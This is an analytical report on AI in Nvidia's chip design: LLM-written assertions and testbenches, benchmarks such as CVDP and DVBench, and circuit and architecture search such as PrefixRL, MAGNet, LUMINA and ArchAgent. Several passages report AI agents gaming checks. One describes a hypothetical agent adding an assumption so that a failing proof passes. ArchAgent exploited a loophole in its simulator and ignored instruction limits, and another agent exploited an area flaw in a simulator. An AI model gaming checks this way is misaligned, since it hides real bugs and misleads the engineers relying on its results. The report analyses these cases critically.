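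On the Ethernet design, the share of statements covered rose from 45% to 100%, but this measure is generous. It counts a line of RTL as covered if the line could affect any signal in a proven assertion. In the memory circuit, for example, it would treat the `turn` logic as covered by `gnt |-> pending` because `turn` affects `gnt`, even though the assertion would hold no matter how `turn` counted.

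One of the paper's example assertions can never fail. It is supposed to check that a signal called `WillSendControlFrame` stays on while the Ethernet controller sends a control frame, but its conditions already require that signal to be on. Jasper would prove the assertion, which would add to the count of successes.

### STELLAR: learning from earlier assertions

*STELLAR* (Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik, 2026) criticises AssertionForge for writing every assertion from scratch when chip companies have years of expert-written ones to copy from. Its system looks for old RTL with the same structure as the new code and shows the model the assertions written for the old code.

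STELLAR first reduces each block of RTL to a fingerprint that records how its conditions nest, how many branches it has and whether a clock controls it. The fingerprint leaves out signal names, so a block that clears `ack` on reset and otherwise copies `req` into it matches one that does the same with `done` and `go`. A search by meaning might miss this match because the names differ. The system retrieves the three or five closest blocks and their assertions from VERT, a public collection of 20,000 such pairs. It also counts the possible paths through the new code and instructs the model to write exactly one assertion for each.

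The counting addresses a weakness of unaided models on blocks with many paths. Without help, GPT-4o mini wrote assertions for both paths in a two-path block but covered only 38% in an eight-path block, while STELLAR stayed near 100%. An assertion that covers a path can still be wrong. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) describes a common mistake with code of the form "if `a`, set `x` to `y`; otherwise, if `b`, set `x` to `z`". A model may assert that `x` equals `z` whenever `b` is true, omitting the condition that `a` must be false.

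STELLAR has a better source of examples than AssertionForge, but it has less information about what the design is meant to do, because its prompt contains the RTL and no specification. Given the memory circuit with the `busy` input, it would probably write that `turn` stays the same while `busy` is 1. A prover would confirm this because it is true of the code, but the assertion treats the cause of the late grant as correct behaviour. Such assertions are still useful for catching accidental changes later. AssertionForge reads the specification, which contains the rule that the circuit is breaking. The two methods could be combined, and Nvidia would be well placed to do this because it has both specifications and old assertions.

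In *Knowledge Graphs, the Missing Link in Agentic AI-based Formal Verification*, Viswambharan, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2026) at the German chipmaker Infineon added the prover's results to the knowledge graph and had GPT-5.2 agents use them to correct failed assertions. On seven small designs, 170 of 214 assertions ended up proven, and 15 were vacuous. The proven share was much higher than AssertionForge's, but the model was newer and the designs were different.

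The correction step helped less than the total suggests. After studying the counterexamples, the agents corrected eight of the 57 assertions that failed at first, and all eight were for one design. The hardest design was a binary search tree, a structure for storing sorted data. Viswambharan and colleagues think its proofs need facts about the whole tree, such as that every value to the left of a node is smaller than the node's own value. These are helper facts like `turn <= 3`, but much harder to find. None of Nvidia's three projects tests whether a model can propose them.

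### CVDP: testbenches, checkers and assertions

In 2025 Nvidia published a much broader benchmark. Pinckney, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*, usually shortened to CVDP, had about 35 hardware engineers write 1,313 problems and kept 783 after quality checks. The problems cover 13 kinds of task. For the coding tasks, a hidden test program decides whether the answer works. These are the scores on some of the problems that a model has to solve in a single reply:

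| Task | Problems | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write RTL from a description | 78 | 48% | 44% | 31% |
| Fix a bug | 36 | 53% | 45% | 32% |
| Write stimuli | 68 | 25% | 16% | 21% |
| Write checkers | 53 | 6% | 10% | 5% |
| Write assertions | 68 | 19% | 12% | 13% |

A checker is the part of a testbench that decides whether the design's outputs are right. All three models did far worse at verification than at design, and often wrote testbenches that weren't valid code. Pinckney and colleagues suggest that testbench code is harder because it reads like a list of steps, whereas RTL describes a structure. This explanation is slightly odd, because models write other step-by-step languages, such as Python, very well. The models may instead have seen few good testbenches in training.

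The checker scores also depend heavily on which problems the benchmark includes. In an analysis of failures that seems to use the larger problem set from before the quality checks, Claude passed 23% of the checker problems instead of 6%. Nvidia apparently removed most of the problems that Claude could solve.

Scores from 2026 are higher, but they probably cover only design and debugging tasks. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 58.6% of the single-reply problems, Claude Opus 4.6 50.7% and GPT Codex-5.3 49.7%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 302 problems. CVDP has 494 single-reply coding problems, or 305 without the stimulus, checker and assertion tasks, which need a commercial simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on the design and debugging tasks average about 43%, so the gain in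 a year was closer to 15 points than to the 25 suggested by the headline figures.

Giving the models tools didn't always help. On 92 harder problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 47% without tools and 42% as a simple agent with a compiler and simulator. The agent solved 48% when Yubeaton and colleagues told it to read every file, write a plan, make the changes and test them. Gemini's successful runs were much more likely to include a simulation than its failed ones.

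Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 97.1% in Nvidia's loop of writing, testing and fixing. That score probably covers verification too, because it is for nine kinds of task, and CVDP has nine kinds of coding task, including stimuli, checkers and assertions. The loop had access to the benchmark's own tests. This is realistic for stimuli, because an engineer can also measure coverage after each run. It is less realistic for checkers, because engineers don't have a hidden program that tests whether their checker is right.

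Systems that can test against CVDP's answers have therefore nearly solved it, but judging by the published scores, models that get one attempt have not. An older benchmark for stimuli is easier. Pinckney and colleagues note that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, could reach close to 100% coverage on it.

This kind of loop is well suited to raising coverage because the simulator reports exactly what the tests missed. *CoverAssert* (2026) applies the idea to assertions by identifying which of the design's functions existing assertions check and requesting more for the others. *ChatSVA* (2026), which uses several specialised agents, reports that 96% of its assertions passed but that they covered 82.5% of the design's functions. A high pass rate therefore doesn't show that the assertions check the whole design.

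### DVBench: a whole verification job

Most of these benchmarks test one step at a time, but a mistake in an early step carries over into later ones. *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tests agents on the whole verification job. For each of 95 designs, an agent receives the specification and a list of the design's inputs and outputs. It has to list the features to verify, plan the tests and write the whole testbench, including a reference model that predicts the right outputs. The agent can simulate the correct design but can't read its RTL.

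Qian and colleagues then run the testbench on the correct design and on ten versions with a planted bug. To succeed, it must accept the correct design, catch all ten bugs and reach at least 90% on four measures of code coverage. The reference model's predictions must also be exactly right on separate, hidden tests. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, the best combination, and for Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code:

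| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Testbench compiles | 100% | 98.9% |
| Accepts the correct design | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| Planted bugs caught, on average | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Catches all ten bugs | 55.8% | 43.2% |
| Reference model exactly right | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| At least 90% on all four coverage measures | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| Meets every criterion | 21.1% | 16.8% |

The 21% probably understates how useful these agents would be at a chip company. Coverage was the hardest criterion, but the agents had no coverage reports and couldn't see the code they were supposed to cover, while an engineer would have both. GPT-6 Astra also took only about 16 minutes per design. A testbench that catches 86% of planted bugs would be a valuable first draft if an engineer then looked for what it missed.

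Better coverage reports wouldn't prevent every missed bug, however. GPT-6 Astra reached the coverage targets on 35 designs, but on ten of those its testbench still missed at least one bug. Qian and colleagues studied 50 of its failures from an earlier run and attributed 70% to tests that didn't distinguish correct from incorrect behaviour. In one case, the testbench for a serial port held each input steady for 64 clock cycles. A faulty design that read the input one cycle late got the same value as a correct one, so adding more tests with the same timing wouldn't have exposed the bug.

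The grant rule has the same weakness. A test that always sends a request when `turn` is 3 gets a grant one cycle later, or two cycles later if there is a single pause for refreshing. Such a test could run a million times without producing a wait of five cycles.

*AgentDV* (2026) reports better results on a similar task. Its agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged a pass rate of 80.9% on public designs that included blocks from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. The agents had the RTL as well as the specification, which makes the task easier. The different scoring probably matters too, since GPT-6 Astra also does very well on DVBench if one counts only the testbenches that accept a correct design.

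### From a benchmark to a GPU

The designs in these benchmarks are much smaller than a GPU. DVBench's range from 142 to 22,722 lines of code. Kang and colleagues considered using real modules from OpenTitan in FVEval, but left them out because each depended on too much other code for a model to read. CVDP avoids this problem by giving models only the files they need. An engineer at Nvidia would first have to find those files among all the company's design code.

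Engineers verify a GPU block by block as well as whole, so the size of the full design matters less for some of the work. An agent that could reliably verify a 20,000-line block would be very useful at Nvidia. But benchmarks of single blocks leave out bugs that appear only when blocks interact, which are among the hardest to find. GPT-6 Astra solved some DVBench tasks at every level of difficulty, but only two at the hardest level when it ran in Claude Code.

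Specifications are also less clear than benchmark questions, though one description in FVEval is accidentally ambiguous and illustrates the problem. It asks for an assertion that a circuit is never "on hold or busy or on continued grant at the same time". GPT-4o wrote an assertion that the three signals are never all on together, but the expert meant that no two of them are. Both readings are reasonable, and Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o partial credit. In a real project, GPT-4o's version would pass on a correct circuit and also on one that was busy and on hold at once, so nobody would have reason to recheck the assertion.

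Another concern is contamination, where the test problems appear in a model's training data. Nvidia put FVEval and CVDP online, and AssertionForge's five designs were already public, so newer models could have learned some of the answers. Qian and colleagues reduced the risk by having experts write new specifications, tests and bugs, but the designs come from GitHub. A model may have learned how a public serial port works in training, even if the test hides the code, whereas an unreleased Nvidia GPU wouldn't be in its training data. Scores on public designs may therefore overstate how well a model would do at Nvidia, and measuring by how much would require a private test.

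Newer benchmarks fix some weaknesses of the old ones. *EquivSVA* (Aditi, 2026) reports that *AssertLLM2* (2026) uses 83 real designs with structured specifications, and scores assertions on whether they catch planted bugs as well as on whether a prover can prove them. Under that rule, the empty Ethernet assertion would earn no points for bug detection.

### What a proof leaves unchecked

Supporters of AI-written assertions can reply that the model's mistakes hardly matter, because the prover, Jasper, checks every assertion mechanically. If GPT-4o writes a false assertion about the design, Jasper finds a counterexample.

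This reply is completely convincing for helper facts. A wrong one, such as `turn <= 2`, fails and wastes only some computing time, while a right one helps prove the assertion the engineer cares about, no matter who proposed it. Proposing helper facts may therefore be the safest use of a language model in verification, but unfortunately Nvidia's benchmarks leave it out.

The reply is much weaker for the assertions themselves, because a prover compares an assertion with the RTL, not with what the specification's author wanted. Zheng and colleagues say a useful assertion must be valid code, express the intended requirement, and refer to the right signals in the right clock cycles. A proof guarantees only the first. If a model wrote `##[1:40]` instead of `##[1:4]`, the prover would confirm that the original memory circuit grants every request within forty cycles.

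Assumptions are another gap. An agent that has to make the failing grant assertion pass could add the assumption that `busy` is always 0. The proof would then succeed, but the bug would remain. Viswambharan and colleagues' agents may add assumptions after a counterexample, but they first try to work out whether the RTL is wrong. Bai and colleagues took the RTL to be correct, so they counted every counterexample as a bad assertion. Verification engineers can't do that, because they are looking for the cases where the RTL is wrong.

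Failed assertions also take time to sort out. For five fairly small designs, AssertionForge wrote 1,644 valid assertions that Jasper didn't prove. Spending ten minutes on each to decide whether it pointed to a real bug would take an engineer 274 hours, or about seven working weeks. Newer models should have a much lower failure rate, but a GPU has far more than five blocks.

Software can do part of the remaining checking. Aditi's dataset has 120 small behaviours, each with four different circuits that do the same thing and three faulty ones. A good assertion about the behaviour should hold for all four correct circuits, its condition should be able to occur, and at least one assertion in the set should fail on each faulty circuit. Aditi tested a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on 24 of the behaviours. Only 93 of the model's 293 usable assertions were provable. For 14 behaviours, the number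 of provable assertions depended on which of the four correct circuits the model had read, which suggests that it was partly reacting to how the code was written. A larger model would probably do better.

Tests like these can't detect a misreading that an AI model repeats in everything it writes. On DVBench, GPT-6 Astra's testbenches accepted 90 correct designs, but in 26 of those cases the reference model inside the testbench was wrong on the hidden tests. The agent had written both the tests and the reference model used to check their results, so the tests never covered the situations that the reference model got wrong.

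Nvidia has some protection against this because its executable model of each GPU exists independently of any agent's testbench. If their results differ, an engineer will find out. The model would probably not help with the grant rule, though, because a program that only has to produce the right results needn't specify the cycle in which a grant arrives. Someone who understands the specification would still have to read that assertion and confirm that four is the right number.

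## Search experiments on circuits and architectures

AI programs have designed adders and similar circuits that Nvidia builds into its GPUs, but no published experiment shows an AI agent choosing the architecture of a GPU that went on sale. Press accounts of Dally's GTC remarks tend to treat circuit search and architecture search as the same thing. Circuit search is used to find the best structure for one small circuit, such as an adder, while architecture search is used to decide how to divide a whole chip between arithmetic, memory and communication with other chips.

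Circuit searches are much easier to automate than architecture searches. Software can measure an adder in under a minute, while evaluating an architecture can take hours. A smaller adder of the same speed is better whatever program the GPU runs, but the best architecture for one program may be a poor choice for another.

### Why nobody can try every design

Suppose an architect has ten parameters to set, such as the number of cores and the size of each cache, and each has eight possible values. That gives 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, designs. If each simulation takes an hour and 1,000 run at once, trying every design takes about 120 years.

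Real searches have the same problem. *LUMINA* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searched a space of about 4.7 million designs for a machine with eight GPUs. It reports that evaluating 1,000 GPU designs on a single AI workload takes 6,000 processor-hours, even with a simplified model of the hardware. At that rate, evaluating all 4.7 million would take 1,000 processors over three years.

Architects therefore use faster and rougher models. One of the simplest is the roofline model, which assumes that either arithmetic or memory limits a chip's speed:

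```
time = max(operations / arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)
```

If a chip's memory delivers 4.8 trillion bytes a second, a task that does one operation per byte can't exceed 4.8 trillion operations a second, however many arithmetic units the chip has. A large matrix multiplication might do 908 operations per byte. The memory could then support over 4,000 trillion operations a second, so the arithmetic units are likely to be the limit. Both tasks come from a test set used at Microsoft Research in *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo, 2026).

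More detailed models take longer to run but leave out less. Zhang and colleagues report that LLMCompass, a simulator for GPUs that run language models, estimates speed and area to within 10% of real hardware. Villa and colleagues report that Nvidia's own NVArchSim runs orders of magnitude faster than most public GPU simulators.

A surrogate model saves more time by learning from designs the simulator has already evaluated. It predicts how an untried design would perform and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Suppose the best design so far scores 100. The surrogate predicts 101 for one new design, give or take 1, and 98 for another, give or take 20. The second may be better to simulate, because it has a fair chance of scoring far above 100. Choosing designs this way is called Bayesian optimisation.

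Most searches also have several goals, so they look for a set of good designs instead of a single best one. Suppose adder A takes up 30 square micrometres and has a delay of 0.20 nanoseconds, B takes up 35 and has a delay of 0.18, and C takes up 36 and has a delay of 0.21. C can be discarded because A and B are each smaller and faster than it. Neither A nor B beats the other on both measures, so both are on the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that can't improve on one measure without getting worse on another.

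### PrefixRL: an adder as a graph

The slow part of addition is the carries, because the leftmost column may depend on every column to its right. A prefix adder speeds this up by working on groups of neighbouring columns. For each group, it computes G, whether the group produces a carry by itself, and P, whether it would pass on a carry that came in from the right. Two neighbouring groups combine like this:

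```
G = G_left OR (P_left AND G_right)
P = P_left AND P_right
```

A four-bit adder with columns 3, 2, 1 and 0 needs the results for groups 1–0, 2–0 and 3–0. The simplest circuit builds each result from the previous one, which takes three combinations in three steps. A faster circuit combines columns 3 and 2 at the same time as columns 1 and 0, then combines the two pairs to get 3–0. It takes two steps but needs a fourth combination, because 2–0 has to be computed separately. Designers draw such a circuit as a graph in which each node is one combination.

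With 64 columns, a designer could include or leave out each of 1,953 optional nodes. The number of possible combinations has 588 digits, although many combinations lead to the same circuit.

*PrefixRL* (2022) describes Nvidia's reinforcement learning program for searching these graphs. It lays the graph out on a grid, with one square for each possible group of columns, and a neural network reads the grid much as it would read an image. At each step, the program does the following:

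1. It adds or removes one node.
2. Ordinary software repairs the graph if necessary. Adding the group 3–1, for example, requires the group 2–1, so the software adds that too if it's missing.
3. A generator turns the graph into logic gates, and a synthesis tool resizes gates, duplicates some and adds others to strengthen signals.
4. The program measures the circuit's area and delay, and receives any improvement as its reward.

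The repair step guarantees that every candidate adds correctly. PrefixRL therefore can't earn a reward for a small, fast adder that gives wrong answers, and the search needs no separate check of the sums.

The neural network learns to estimate the total improvement each possible move will eventually lead to. PrefixRL can therefore make an adder worse for a few steps if that leads to a better one. A weight sets how much area matters compared with delay. If area counts for 0.7 and delay for 0.3, a move that improves area by 2 units and worsens delay by 1 gets a reward of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. Nvidia trained separate agents with different weights to find different parts of the Pareto frontier.

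Synthesis takes up most of the training time. Nvidia's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that synthesizing a 64-bit adder takes about 35 seconds. The 64-bit training described in *PrefixRL* took 500,000 steps, which would require about 200 days of synthesis on one machine. Nvidia used 192 synthesis workers and 14 GPUs and finished in about five days.

That comes to about 1,700 GPU-hours, but Nvidia reports over 32,000 for the 64-bit case, with 256 processors supporting each GPU. The larger figure probably covers many agents with different weights, and the runs may also have been bigger, since the company's post presents newer results than the paper. Either figure is a lot of computing for one adder, but it could be worthwhile because Nvidia can copy a finished adder into a chip thousands of times without redesigning it.

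### What "20 or 30%" measures

Dally said at GTC that PrefixRL's adders were 20 or 30% better than human ones. The published figures are all for area at equal delay:

| Adder | Compared with | Area saved |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | Published designs | Up to 16.0% |
| 64-bit | Published designs | Up to 30.2% |
| 64-bit | An adder from a leading commercial design tool | 25% |

His range fits the two 64-bit results, which he was probably rounding from memory. But both are best cases, and the 32-bit result falls below his range. "Human" is a loose description of the 25% comparison, which was with an adder produced by a commercial tool. That comparison is more useful for Nvidia, because its designers would otherwise use such a tool.

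Nvidia reports that its Hopper GPUs, announced in 2022, contain nearly 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits. This is good evidence that the method works well enough for a commercial product, but it probably saves very little area. The PrefixRL adder Nvidia uses as an example takes up 31.4 square micrometres, about 10 less than the tool's version. If all 13,000 circuits saved that much, the total would be 0.14 square millimetres on a chip of about 800, or less than 0.02%. Savings in power or delay could matter more, since adders are in constant use.

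Researchers elsewhere have continued this work with other kinds of AI. In *PrefixGPT*, for example, Ding, Ning and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to generate whole adders from scratch.

### MAGNet: Nvidia's published architecture search

*MAGNet* (2019), by Venkatesan, Shao, Dally and colleagues, is Nvidia's clearest published example of AI exploring architectures. The system it describes uses no language model and designs accelerators, which are chips specialised for running neural networks.

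Every MAGNet accelerator follows the same template, a grid of processing elements that each contain multipliers and small memories. The template has 14 parameters, including the number of elements, the size of each memory, the number of bits in each value and the dataflow, which determines what data stay next to the multipliers.

The dataflow matters because moving data can use more energy than the arithmetic. Hardware that keeps a weight in place has to repeatedly fetch and store the running totals that the weight contributes to, while hardware that keeps a total in place has to repeatedly fetch weights. In one configuration, the first approach spent 55% of the energy on the memory for totals, and the second spent 54% on the memory for weights. Arithmetic took 29% in both.

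Venkatesan and colleagues responded by adding small stores beside the multipliers so the hardware could reuse both weights and totals. According to AIwire (2020), Dally said that this extra storage raised the share of energy spent on useful computation from about a third to 60%. People came up with this idea, the most important one, after simulations showed them where the energy went. The automatic search then compared the new dataflows with the old ones and chose the memory sizes.

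That search used Bayesian optimisation. A surrogate model picked the most promising configuration, with an occasional random choice so that the search didn't settle too early on one kind of design. MAGNet generated the RTL, and standard tools synthesised it and simulated its gates to estimate power. The results improved the surrogate's next predictions. The published runs stop at about 100 configurations.

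For each configuration, MAGNet also had to choose how to divide the neural network's work among the processing elements. This choice could change speed and energy use tenfold on the same hardware, so a search that skipped it could easily reject a good chip because the work had been divided badly.

The best 8-bit design used 69 femtojoules per operation on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. That was 43% less than the 121 used by the baseline, a MAGNet configuration resembling Nvidia's earlier accelerator NVDLA. The new design also did 2.1 times as much work per unit of area. On two other networks, it used 24% and 30% less energy than the baseline. A 4-bit design used only 40 femtojoules per operation but lost 18% in accuracy. The team reduced that loss to under 1% by retraining the network for the design.

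Those results come from simulation, but Nvidia later built a related chip. Dally said in his NUS lecture, transcribed in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, that the MAGNet prototype reached about 100 trillion operations per second per watt. *A 95.6-TOPS/W Deep Learning Inference Accelerator* reports that the chip reached 95.6 trillion on a benchmark layer at a very low voltage, and 38.7 trillion on BERT-Base, a real language network, at its normal voltage.

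eeNews Europe's *ai inference engine on 5nm hits 95tops w* puts the chip's area at 0.153 square millimetres and its clock speed at between 152 and 1,760 MHz. If the lowest speed goes with the lowest voltage, as it usually does, the chip was most efficient when running at less than a tenth of its top speed.

It isn't clear how much of this efficiency came from the search, because the chip also used a much newer manufacturing process than the 2019 designs and a new 4-bit number format in which each small group of values has its own scale factor. Dally said in the same lecture that Nvidia builds accelerators partly to try out ideas for GPUs, and scaling small groups is now part of Blackwell's 4-bit format. That idea came from Nvidia's researchers, and there is no sign that the automatic search also influenced the commercial GPU.

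*Voyager* (2025), which describes a later accelerator generator, criticises MAGNet for lacking a software stack and requiring engineers to map networks onto the hardware by hand. But Venkatesan and colleagues describe an automatic mapper, so *Voyager* may mean that MAGNet had no compiler that could take a whole network and run it.

### Language models that look for bottlenecks

Nvidia doesn't seem to have published a comparable experiment in which language-model agents explore GPU architectures. Its design-automation group says its research runs from RTL design to the final checks before manufacture, which leaves out architecture. This is weak evidence about what Nvidia does internally, since other groups handle architecture and Nvidia has good reason to keep its plans for future GPUs secret.

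The closest published work comes from Microsoft. In LUMINA, a language model reads the simulator's code to learn which parameters affect which results, and the system makes small changes to measure the size of each effect. It then simulates a design, finds the main bottleneck and expands whatever would relieve it. To offset the extra area, it shrinks the part that matters least.

Zhang and colleagues looked for designs that beat Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, in area and in speed at running GPT-3. They counted both the time to the first token and the time for each later one. Under the roofline model, 421 of LUMINA's 1,000 candidates beat the A100 on all three measures, compared with 24 for the best conventional search. They then switched to LLMCompass, which was so slow that 20 evaluations took about a week. LUMINA found six better designs in those 20 attempts, and the conventional searches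 found none. These are its best two, with times and area relative to the A100:

| | A100 | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 108 | 64 | 96 |
| Size of each multiplier array | 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 |
| Links to other chips | 12 | 24 | 18 |
| Memory channels | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Time to first token | 1 | 0.717 | 0.592 |
| Time per later token | 1 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Area | 1 | 0.772 | 0.952 |

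Zhang and colleagues report that Design A has 1.77 times the A100's speed per unit of area on later tokens, but the ratio calculated from their times and areas is 1.37. Two entries in their table seem to be swapped.

Design A has 2.4 times as many multipliers in its arrays as the A100 and takes up 23% less area. This could be realistic, because the A100 has to serve many purposes and Design A only has to run GPT-3. It could also mean that the simulator underestimates the area that big arrays need. The three measures didn't include power, so a design could score well on them and still run too hot.

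The conventional searches were also a weak baseline, since they used no knowledge of hardware and had only 20 attempts to learn from. An experienced architect would look for the bottleneck, as LUMINA does. Researchers also helped LUMINA by studying its language model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions about tuning parameters and writing rules to prevent them, which raised the model's score from 40% to 63%.

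### Do agents use what they know about hardware?

Sharan and colleagues tested whether an agent understands architecture or is just good at searching. Their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, set 15 parameters of a GPU to make nine matrix multiplications as fast as possible within a fixed area. It saw the parameters' real names in some runs and only variables called x0 to x14, with values between 0 and 1, in others. The simulator and the possible designs were the same in both cases. In some runs, a second agent, the critic, reviewed the results and suggested where to look next.

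| Agent | Best time in any run (µs) | Average of each run's best (µs) | Simulator calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real names | 709.9 | 718.9 | 58 |
| Real names, with critic | 713.8 | 744.2 | 128 |
| Anonymous variables, with critic | 719.3 | 781.0 | 151 |
| Anonymous variables | 750.1 | 819.9 | 194 |

Without a critic, giving the agent the names led to designs that were 12.3% faster on average and reduced simulator calls by 70%. The agent's notes resembled an architect's. At one point, the agent described the caches as bigger than necessary and shrank them to make room for more cores. When one of the multiplications slowed down, it noted that the caches mattered after all.

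The best design was 5.4% faster than a simulated H200, a more recent Nvidia GPU. Even the agent with anonymous variables matched the H200 in its best run, so matching a general-purpose GPU on nine chosen multiplications evidently takes no knowledge of hardware. Sharan and colleagues make a similar point and warn that they had only five or six runs of each kind.

Agents do much worse on architecture problems when they cannot run simulations. *ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 20 problems covering processors, memory systems and accelerators. With a ready-made simulation set-up, all four matched or beat the baseline designs overall. When they had to submit designs without simulating them, only GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex stayed above the baseline. Even GPT-5.5 passed the performance-prediction test only 15% of the time.

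The two studies are compatible, because an agent may know enough to guess where a good design might be and still need a simulator to check the guess. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are useful assistants for optimisation but not yet autonomous architects. Stronger models have come out since, so agents may now be closer to working autonomously.

More recent papers address broader problems. *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026) tests an agent's accelerator designs on six language models of 8 to 671 billion parameters. *Agentic AI for Heterogeneous System Design Across Chip, Scale-Up, and Scale-Out Domains* (2026) uses agents to choose the chips, the links between them and the wider network together. This is closer to Nvidia's problem, since Nvidia sells whole systems.

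### Inventing a mechanism

Agents can also write new logic instead of choosing values for existing parameters. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a project of Google and the University of California, Berkeley, used Gemini models to design rules for what a processor should discard when its cache is full. The models wrote each rule as code for the ChampSim simulator, and the system kept developing the rules that made programs run fastest.

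In two days, ArchAgent produced a rule that beat the best earlier one by 5.3% on programs from Google's data centres. On an older and heavily studied set of programs, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%. That gain is small, but improvements in this field are usually only 1 to 3%. The researchers gave ArchAgent the code of the best earlier rule as a starting point.

*Agentic Architect* (2026) reports gains of 1.4 to 1.7% over the same earlier rule. It also describes a branch predictor (a circuit that guesses which instructions a program will need next) that kept 97.6% of a leading design's speed in about a tenth of the area. An architect could well prefer the smaller circuit to a slightly faster one. These experiments concern ordinary processors, but a similar system could presumably improve a GPU's caches.

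### Does the search just find flaws in the simulator?

The main objection to all these results is that a search maximises the simulator's score, and exploiting a flaw in the simulator can be the easiest way to do that. Gupta and colleagues report that ArchAgent found and exploited a loophole in ChampSim, and they call this a "simulator escape". They note that such simulators were built for people acting in good faith. Their models also sometimes ignored the limits in the instructions and proposed rules that real hardware could not implement.

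Sharan and colleagues' experiment may contain a subtler example. The largest single improvement in one run came after the agent noticed that the simulator added no area when the arithmetic units processed bigger blocks of a matrix, so it made the blocks bigger. Sharan and colleagues present this as good reasoning, which it was under the simulator's rules. On a real chip, bigger blocks would probably need more wiring and storage, so some of the 5.4% lead over the H200 may not be real.

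Even random errors in a simulator can lead a search to choose the wrong design. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally fast, but the simulator's estimates are typically off by 3% in either direction. The design with the best estimate will seem nearly 10% faster than it is, because it had the most favourable error. With 20 designs, it will still seem more than 5% faster. A search that needs few samples is therefore less affected by random error. But an agent that reads the simulator's code, as LUMINA's does, could find a systematic flaw much sooner than a blind search would.

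The usual safeguard is to check the best results again with slower, more accurate tools. Gupta and colleagues developed their rules on runs of 100 million instructions, then tested them on runs of a billion. Some gains disappeared in the longer runs. The researchers also checked by hand that the final rules could be built in hardware.

*PrefixRL* reports that agents trained on a simple formula for area and delay produced adders that lost their advantage after real synthesis. Nvidia avoided this by running synthesis at every step, and the resulting adders kept their advantage when its researchers repeated the comparison with a commercial tool and an industrial 8-nanometre cell library.

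This is much less convincing for a whole GPU. An accurate estimate of area and power requires RTL, which architects don't yet have when they are comparing designs. MAGNet could generate it automatically because its accelerators all followed one simple template. Without such a generator, a team would need months to find out that an architecture's apparent advantage was an artefact of the simulator, so it could check very few candidates this way.

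Checking only the top-ranked designs also misses good ones that the fast model wrongly rejected. Running the slower tools on a few random and low-ranked designs as well would show how often the fast model gets the order wrong. Nvidia could do this more easily than most companies because it has real measurements and finished RTL for many past GPUs, and could test whether its simulators rank those correctly. That test would still reveal little about how accurately the simulators rank designs unlike any Nvidia has built, which are the kind an AI search is supposed to find.

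## Reports of AI in use at Nvidia

Nvidia has published one figure for how much work AI does in its hardware teams, about 16 years' worth in one year. That is probably no more than 1 or 2% of those teams' work. The better-known figures, such as a tripling of code output, seem to come mostly from software development.

### How many engineers use AI

Nobody seems to have published a count of ChipNeMo's users. According to TweakTown's *AI to make AI*, Business Insider reported that Nvidia had not commented on using ChipNeMo to produce GPUs. The published counts are for Cursor, Anysphere's program for writing code with a language model.

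Most of the claims about Cursor come from Huang or from Cursor itself. Dataconomy reports an interview with Huang, and Fortune (2025) reports a staff meeting that Business Insider listened to. Cursor's sales page includes a testimonial from him. The claim about code output comes from a Cursor blog post, which Plushcap's *NVIDIA commits 3x more code across 30,000 developers with Cursor* summarises.

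| Date | Speaker | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Huang, in an interview | All of Nvidia's software engineers and chip designers use Cursor |
| November 2025 | Huang, to staff | Nvidia's software engineers use Cursor |
| Undated | Huang, on Cursor's sales page | AI assists every Nvidia engineer, "some 40,000" |
| Undated | Cursor, on its blog | Over 30,000 Nvidia developers use Cursor, and they commit three times as much code |

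The figure of 40,000 is probably too high for engineers alone. AI Magazine's *Why Nvidia CEO Wants ‘Every Task’ to be Automated With AI* reports that Nvidia had 36,000 employees in total at the end of its 2025 financial year. The company has kept hiring since, but its staff also includes salespeople and lawyers.

Both companies gain from these claims, because Cursor sells the program and Nvidia sells hardware that runs AI. Nvidia also invested in Cursor in November 2025, as part of a $2.3 billion funding round (SiliconANGLE (2025)).

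The number of users is weak evidence of how useful the program is, because Huang was pressing his staff to use AI. At the November meeting, he responded to reports that some managers had told their teams to use less AI by asking "Are you insane?", according to Fortune. AI Magazine quotes him as telling staff that if AI doesn't work for a task, they should "use it until it does". An engineer who follows this advice counts as a user even if the tool slows her down. Huang's quoted remarks don't explain why the managers objected.

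Only the October claim covers chip designers, and it gives no number, but the size of a design team allows a rough estimate. Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia vice president, said that a new GPU takes close to 1,000 people, according to TweakTown, and Dally's apparent figure of 3,000 person-years implies about 1,500. One GPU's team would therefore be 3 to 5% of the 30,000 Cursor users at Nvidia. Nvidia designs several chips at once, so the total number of hardware designers is higher, but most of the 30,000 could easily be software developers.

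### Three times as much code

The claim about code output grew stronger as it spread. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia now produces three times as much code as before AI* compares current output with output before AI. But it also quotes an Nvidia vice president, whose name it gives as Wei Luio, as saying that Nvidia had other AI coding tools before Cursor. He mentions "significant increases in development velocity" but gives no number.

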